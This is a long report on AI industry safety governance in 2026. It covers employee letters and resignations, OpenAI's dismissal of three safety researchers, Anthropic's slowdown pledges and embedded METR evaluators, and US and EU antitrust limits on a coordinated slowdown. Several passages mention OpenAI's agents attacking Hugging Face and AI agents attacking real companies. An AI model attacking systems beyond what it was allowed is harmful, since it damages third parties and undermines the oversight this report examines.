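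The largest letter was *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, which asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI if necessary. A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories, and there were 1,324 by early August, according to Willison. Mowshowitz quotes a comparison with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures on the evening of 28 July | Share of employees |
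|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These percentages understate support among researchers, because the totals include sales and office staff. They also don't measure disagreement, since someone may agree with a letter and not sign it. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta accounted for all but 18 of the signatures in the earlier copy of the list, and Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Employee pressure is therefore likely to be strongest at companies that already worry about safety and weakest at the rivals they most fear.

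Signing also carried little risk at some companies. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some still saw a risk.

The letter drew broad support partly because of what it left out. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused the signatories of understating the danger. Mowshowitz replied that the vague wording let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether to slow down immediately. The letter is therefore good evidence that many employees want the option of a slowdown, but not that they would enforce one.

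### A resignation that cost something

Jacob Coxon, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to Huamani (2026), Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI and said that neither was acting responsibly. Few people could compare the two companies from the inside, so it was harder for either to dismiss the accusation as a rival's propaganda.

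Coxon left two months before any of the shares in Anthropic's pay package would have vested, Mills reported, and so no longer had anything to gain by making the company's technology sound powerful. The resignation post got more than 115 million views in about a day. Coxon urged other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

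Researchers who resign to enforce a safety norm can speak more freely but lose access to what the company does next. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain may be less likely to object. For example, a company might have 100 safety researchers, 30 of whom would refuse dangerous work. If 20 of those 30 resign in protest and the company replaces them with people who would not refuse, only 10 of the 100 would still refuse.

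### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

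OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted by CBS News. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose specific reasons.

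Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email, and that the company had granted this access for recruiting and then failed to remove it on request. Balesni had been discussing the commitments on readable reasoning with people at other organisations, and said the three researchers lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's short-term interests. All three denied leaking information about Astra's design to the press, and said the leak had damaged their work between companies.

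On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. This is consistent with either an attempt to hide a leak or ordinary caution about security, and the missing messages make it harder to check which explanation is right. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders.

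OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. A company that lets outsiders see its systems has to trust its staff with secrets, and a careless disclosure could make its managers less willing to let evaluators in at all. But the effect of the dismissals on other employees depends on what they believe happened. Korbak and colleagues warned that employees no longer knew which conversations could lose them their jobs, and asked OpenAI to publish clear rules for working with outside groups. Such rules would help even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees could report a problem without guessing what was allowed.

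Internal warnings may not be a substitute. Two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the Democrats' letter, which cited The New York Times. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

### Why most researchers stay quiet

Researchers face a collective action problem of their own, because a warning is a public good. Suppose a researcher holds $3 million in unvested shares and thinks speaking out carries a 20% risk of dismissal. The expected cost to the researcher is $600,000, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer industry. A joint letter eases this problem, because a company can dismiss three people much more easily than the 394 OpenAI employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by October.

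Confidentiality terms have also made it riskier for researchers to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to cancel departing employees' vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. It withdrew the threat after press reports. Contracts can still forbid researchers from disclosing technical secrets that a rival or an evaluator may need to judge whether a new model design is safe.

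Researchers have also complained about limits on what they can publish. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and said that the limits had become increasingly restrictive. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of advanced AI. Both chose to leave, so their accounts may not be typical.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives whistleblower protection to employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not give the same protection to someone who tells a journalist, an outside evaluator or a researcher at a rival company, though norms would spread between companies through such disclosures.

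Researchers also disagree about whom to trust. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, who placed the most trust in scientific and international organisations to develop AI in the public interest. They trusted most Western technology companies more than they trusted Facebook, Chinese companies or the military. The survey is too old to show what researchers think of today's developers, but it suggests that an independent evaluator might find allies inside companies more easily than a rival would. In any case, many researchers do not share the alarm. More than half of those in the November 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but a large minority did not.

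### Whether the letters and warnings changed anything

Companies often moved in the direction their employees wanted soon after a letter or resignation, but in each case there was another likely cause.

| Action by employees | What followed | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | OpenAI defended its existing arrangements | It had already dropped its threat to cancel shares |
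| Pentagon letter, February 2026 | Altman endorsed the limits, then OpenAI signed its own deal | Altman was already negotiating |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack about a week earlier |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development within days | The attack, and private talks between companies |

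The US government had also forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 before the July letter, according to Fortune (2026). The companies therefore had reasons to prefer an organised slowdown to sudden restrictions, regardless of what their employees signed. Axios attributes OpenAI's pause of some of its development to the Hugging Face attack.

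Earlier resignations offer a rough comparison. Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI. He described a bad equilibrium in which companies that cut corners push everyone to speed up (Fortune (2025)). Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril (NE Herald, *'World in peril'* (2026)). Neither resignation produced a joint call to slow down, and later in the month Sharma left, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Coxon's warning was blunter, but it also came after AI agents had attacked real companies. This fits Haas's view that experts gain influence when events leave leaders unsure what to do.

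Coxon's resignation probably led the companies to make their public statements sooner, since the statements came within a week of it and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) linked the two. The resignation is less likely to have changed what the companies' leaders wanted, since Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one reason for supporting a slowdown, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a joint standards body.

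The Pentagon letter is the best test of whether employees can enforce a norm, because OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to ignore them. OpenAI signed the contract, and although employees may have influenced the terms, they did not get the united refusal they had asked for. Employee letters have worked best when company leaders already agreed with them, so the letters are more useful for building trust between companies that want to cooperate than for restraining a company that doesn't.

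## The slowdown pledges of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, the heads of several frontier developers said they wanted to move from racing to pacing, which means limiting the growth of AI capabilities to the pace of safety work. Anthropic took some steps alone. By early December, the other companies had mostly offered agreement in principle.

### From an essay to an accord

Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company promised to spend the coming months working out with governments, researchers and rivals whether one was practical. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) replied that the hard part is getting rivals, especially rival states, to commit, rather than working out what to do.

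On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
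3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

An international agreement could begin with a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. ABC News reported that Amodei thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to limit how fast AI may improve itself.

Amodei proposed a slowdown, not a halt to training. He wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AIs above a specified level of capability. Amodei's version is looser,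 since a company whose safety work kept up would not have to slow down.

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, and that it did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI had also ruled out going public in 2026, citing safety.

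OpenAI disclosed that month that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the three planned to launch a standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without the government supervision that Hassabis had proposed. Without a regulator to enforce its standards, the body would need its own penalties to avoid the weakness of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program.

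On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

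In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and thresholds that would hold back models whose safety had not kept pace with their abilities. He also announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law.

### Who promised what

The pledges differ in how much they depended on other companies.

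| Kind of pledge | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, a training delay, a pause in releases, and a 14-day wait before new models help to build their successors |
| Unilateral | OpenAI | Embedded evaluators, and no share offering in 2026 |
| Dependent on rivals or governments | Anthropic | Common limits on the rate of progress, and agreements with China |
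| Dependent on rivals | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | A joint standards body |
| Joint but voluntary | The six signatories of the Accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| Endorsement | Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella | Slower development |

Even the unilateral pledges are not firm. Parekh notes that Amodei described Anthropic's November steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could drop them without breaking its word.

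Signing the Accord is poor evidence that a company supports pacing. Nvidia signed it even though Huang had argued against slowing down, which suggests that a company could accept its terms and still favour racing.

### How embedded evaluators work

Embedded evaluators work inside the company they assess, as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun embedding a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment and workspace. They can see roughly as much in Anthropic's systems as its own risk assessors can.

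METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories fixed in advance, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. METR can then tell readers that Anthropic required a removal, and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed information.

This arrangement could build trust between companies that would never let each other inspect their records. Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether Anthropic has delayed a training run. An evaluator can look at Anthropic's records and report only the answer. Evaluators could also reveal hidden internal progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden progress can make pacing collapse.

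METR's first reports under the new arrangement, published on 5 November, revealed that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

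METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic, its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That aim is reasonable in a race, but the removal means that rivals have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

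According to Brinsa, Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the whole assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out that evaluators who test only a model may miss what it can do when other software is built around it. She added that results from different evaluation methods are hard to compare, which would be a particular problem for companies trying to judge whether a rival is as careful as they are.

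METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the report as a sign that time was running out. For an agreement between companies, the width of the range matters as much as the estimate, because if developers had agreed to go no faster than 1.5 times the old rate, METR could not have told whether Anthropic was complying. It could more easily check a rule about when a specific event happens, such as the start of a training run.

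Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had.

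METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic seven weeks later, which is evidence that it would not simply repeat what the company wanted. But METR lacks the legal authority that bank supervisors have, and it can stay inside Anthropic only as long as the company allows it. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

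The pledge was also a smaller change for Anthropic than it appears. METR had started its assessment on 12 August, a month before Amodei's first essay, and had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year.

### What Anthropic gave up in November

Anthropic's biggest sacrifice was probably to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by then. Amodei noted that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

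The delay is small relative to the speed of progress. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate, as METR estimated, then even with all progress stopped for six weeks, it would make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 1.77 years. In practice, progress would continue during the delay because researchers can prepare the next run while they wait.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. During that time, it could still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

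This kind of wait sets a company's research back by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the work done during a 14-day wait would have taken about 11.7 days with the new model, so the company loses about 2.3 days. In general, if the new model would make research *k* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets research back by *W*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

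| Effect of the new model on research speed | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 2.3 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
| Twice as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |

The rule would slow a company most when AI was speeding up research most, as Amodei wants. But a company could get around a rule that covers only "significantly" more capable models by training a series of slightly better ones, unless the increases were added together.

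The wait is also meant to leave time for checks, but 14 days may be too short for an outside evaluator. METR's assessment took 78 days, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. A check on a single model might be quicker.

It is harder to estimate how much Anthropic gave up with its other steps. It paused the general release of new frontier models until the systems that detect misuse improve, but Rojas reported that its current models stayed on sale. Anthropic will lose little if the pause ends before the delayed model is ready. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities. That is roughly 2% of its employees, based on the LinkedIn figures from July, although the loss to capability research would be larger than 2%. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security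 problems in its own systems, which mostly protects Anthropic and would have been worth doing whatever its rivals did.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors like caution. The shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, and the prices Parekh gives imply that they had already recovered by about 10% before Amodei's essay appeared. Investors may also have hoped for a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals, or judged that six weeks did not matter. In early December customers could still buy the same models, so they had little to react to.

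### Whether other developers followed

By 5 December, rivals had had only five days to match Anthropic's training delay. Embedded evaluators are a fairer test of whether rivals would follow Anthropic, because Amodei had proposed them twelve weeks earlier. OpenAI had promised to follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic said the signatories of the Accord had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company could do that without giving anyone lasting access to its internal work. OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, its technical contact for METR, may also make its staff less willing to talk openly to evaluators.

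OpenAI was still working out what pacing would involve. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that the company would find it hard to pace AI, and harder still to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

Model releases did not visibly slow between the two essays. Anthropic released the record-setting Fable 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei's first essay, and OpenAI roughly matched it within days. But releases are a poor measure of whether training slowed, because companies may have trained the models released in November before making any pledges.

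The episode partly fits an assurance game, in which a company does best to match a rival that has visibly committed to being careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, the company does best to exploit such a rival. A company that slows down first in the hope that others will follow is therefore acting as if it were in an assurance game. But it might also slow down because doing so benefits it even if no one follows, perhaps by attracting recruits or protecting it from theft.

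The endorsements cannot show which game the companies are in. In both games, a company benefits when its rival is careful, so it has reason to praise a general slowdown whether or not it intends to take part. The important question is whether OpenAI, Google and xAI slow down even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

A small first step can be sensible even if the company taking it is not very confident that rivals will follow. Suppose a company would lose 1 unit of value from a six-week delay, and joint pacing would be worth 5 units more to it than racing. The delay is worthwhile if it has more than a 20% chance of bringing about joint pacing. If a six-month delay lost the company 4 units, it would need more than an 80% chance, though it would be better evidence of good faith because the company gives up more. Askell and colleagues' advice to build trust in small reciprocal steps supports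 starting with something like six weeks, as long as rivals then take a step of their own.

None of these arrangements included Chinese developers. Amodei estimated that the American lead over China was rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers do not slow down too, a six-week delay uses up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The year or two that Amodei hoped to gain for alignment work is longer than the whole lead. His plan therefore works only if China also slows down or if export controls on chips hold it back enough. He has asked for tighter controls.

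Even if AI progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the pledges contributed. A shortage of chips, government restrictions or technical difficulties could have the same effect, and there is no comparable industry without pledges to measure against. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have started training in November, since that date comes from Amodei. This single case does show that a leading developer can announce a delay without its share price collapsing. The evidence of cooperation would be stronger if rivals delayed their own training after Anthropic did, and if Anthropic's next decision depended on whether they had.

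### Doubts about the motives

Some critics see the pledges as empty. The endorsements required little sacrifice, and the timing of Anthropic's steps invites suspicion. The company announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading and three weeks after it released a record-setting model, when it had the least to lose by waiting. But a company that only wanted good publicity could have stopped at the first essay, which had already won the support of most of its rivals' leaders.

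Karpf granted that Amodei's fear might be genuine but objected that the leading company should not decide how fast everyone develops AI. A slowdown that applies to all companies preserves the leader's advantage. This argument was stronger in September than at the end of November, when OpenAI's models were about level with Anthropic's. Amodei's proposed law would also exempt smaller competitors, since it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It could still protect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from being overtaken by one another.

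The share offerings give mixed evidence. Anthropic went ahead with its own, and some sceptics had already read its warnings in June as a business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". OpenAI put off its offering, which let Anthropic approach investors first, but it is unclear how much OpenAI gave up by waiting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI was raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it still had access to investors. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait, since Anthropic was ahead of it when it made the decision.

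Many people who share Amodei's fears think the pledges are too weak. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's proposed law but thinks even the highest safety standards in Anthropic's "race to the top" are far too low. Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. He has said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

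## Whether competition law lets rivals agree on safety

The pledges of autumn 2026 did not include a joint limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Such a limit could solve their collective action problem, but like a cartel, it would be an agreement between competitors to hold back better products.

An agreement between AI companies to slow down research could raise their profits even if it made nobody safer. Suppose two companies each have $20 billion a year left after running costs and spend $16 billion of it on research, mainly to keep up with each other. If both halve their research spending, neither gains on the other, and each company's annual profit rises from $4 billion to $12 billion. A court therefore cannot assume that companies that agree to slow down are doing it for safety.

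### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and joint limits on output, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend these agreements by pointing to their good effects.

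Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could put a coordinated pause in the second group, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The pause might be unlawful even under the rule of reason. In 1978, an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public.

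AI companies could more easily defend an agreement that helps competition work. Buyers cannot inspect a model for safety, so a common test could help them choose between models. A joint slowdown is much harder to defend this way. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out whether the court would be.

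Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a joint slowdown makes the service worth 5% less than it would have been. Together they lose $240 million a year, so the companies could owe $720 million for each year of the slowdown.

The threat of a lawsuit lowers *a*, the payoff from mutual cooperation. In the assurance game with *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, the trust threshold was two thirds. An expected legal cost of 0.5 for slowing down together raises the threshold to 80%, and at a cost of 1, a company has to be certain that its rival will cooperate.

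### What companies can already do together

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing an agreement normally owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. But the Act generally does not protect terms that restrict the members' other research. It could cover a joint project on monitoring AI models, but not a promise by each company to slow its own work.

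Since 2004, similar protection has covered organisations that write standards through an open and balanced process, but not the companies that take part. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might therefore qualify while its three founders did not.

Companies can also request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter does not stop customers or state governments from suing. Miller nevertheless argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

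No court appears to have ruled on an AI safety agreement, so this ranking applies general principles:

| Agreement | Legal risk in the US | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low | A warning about a flaw need not reveal prices or product plans |
| Common tests | Fairly low | Each company still decides what to release |
| Common release standards | Moderate | They can keep products and newcomers off the market |
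| Joint limit on development speed | High | It restricts what every company supplies |

Release standards are riskier than tests because competitors can misuse standards. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's code. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying protected from antitrust liability.

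The legal risk of a joint slowdown also depends on its design. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. The risk is small if each company decides for itself. It is greater if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, because one company's failed test can still stop another's work. A formal pact between the companies is riskiest. Clear commitments, inspections and penalties would make rivals more likely to keep such a pact, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

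### The position in the European Union

Article 101 of the EU's main competition rules bans agreements that limit "technical development". Companies can defend an agreement if it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. They have to judge this for themselves, because the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). If they get it wrong, the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

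Constantin adds that the only soft safe harbour the Commission has since written for competitors' standards covers sustainability. The Commission's guidelines go somewhat further than this suggests, because they also treat open, transparent and voluntary technical standards as normally lawful. They give no similar assurance for an agreement among competitors to limit how fast they develop AI.

In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that agreed to hold back a technology that may cause harm would have a better claim that consumers benefit than the carmakers, who held back one that reduces harm.

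### The lawsuit against four developers

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. They claim the four companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, making subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

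The case, Buist v. Anthropic PBC, seeks triple damages and a court order. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, says the complaint contains no internal documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. It relies on press reports and executives' public statements:

| Date | Statement | What the plaintiffs say it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei proposes a slowdown and says some safety talks would need a waiver | An offer, made with knowledge of the legal risk |
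| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agree | Acceptance |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an exemption | Intent to go ahead anyway |
| 15 September | OpenAI's Chris Lehane says it has worked with Anthropic and Google for several weeks | Confirmation |

The four companies had not commented when the first reports appeared. Lehane has said publicly that rivals in other industries also help each other on safety, which is the closest thing to a defence so far.

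In court, the companies could argue that they never made an agreement. Plaintiffs need facts that suggest one, and similar statements by competitors are not enough by themselves. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", includes no speed, date or penalty. But an agreement does not have to be a signed contract. In 1939, the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had known of a plan for joint action and taken part in it.

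The plaintiffs would also have trouble proving their losses. Within two months of Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released better models, and Anthropic had cut its price. Subscribers would have to show that they would otherwise have received something even better. But they would not need to prove past losses to seek a court order against a future slowdown.

The claim looks weak on these statements alone, because nobody promised a particular limit. It would be much stronger if the companies later adopted one. In early December the case appeared to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make executives more guarded about their plans, which would make it harder for rivals to trust each other.

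### Whether the companies need an exemption

Amodei wrote that some of the coordination that would slow AI the most is "legally challenging" and needs government support. He asked officials to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but did not ask them to join the talks. OpenAI says it doesn't need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety.

Both companies can be right because they mean different kinds of cooperation. OpenAI's position is reasonable for sharing incident reports and probably for common tests. Amodei's is more convincing for a joint limit on the rate of progress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. That request goes well beyond what either had said in September.

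Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. This would mostly protect the cooperation that already carries the least legal risk. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But Claims Journal reported in September that no AI proposal was likely to pass by the end of 2026.

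Informal support from the White House would not protect the companies. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that a price-fixing scheme would have been illegal even if officials had known about it or tacitly approved it.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted government guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Another argued that competition agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so their answers are not a survey of the profession.

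### The objection that incumbents want protection

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Speaking personally, he argued that the regulation would keep out new competitors, and the exemption could then let established companies compete less with one another (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs.

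Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. In a post reproduced by The Code, he cites California's frontier AI law, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and says pacing would restrict only the very best models. This answers the charge about small start-ups better than the one about serious challengers, because a company could catch up freely but would face the limit just as it was about to overtake the leaders.

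Amodei's proposals of November 2026 also protect Anthropic less than a cartel would want. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying a federal law should not shield companies from lawsuits for harm they cause.

Some critics of self-regulation support government rules. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, called big tech's efforts to regulate itself "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Karpf argues that inspectors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. If that is right, the danger of capture supports having public officials set and enforce limits more than it supports having no limits.

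### What a binding rule would change

Felstead points out that if a law required every developer to stop at a certain danger level, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Developers could then slow down together without legal penalty. The law would also reduce the risk of falling behind by stopping alone and the advantage to be gained by continuing while others stop.

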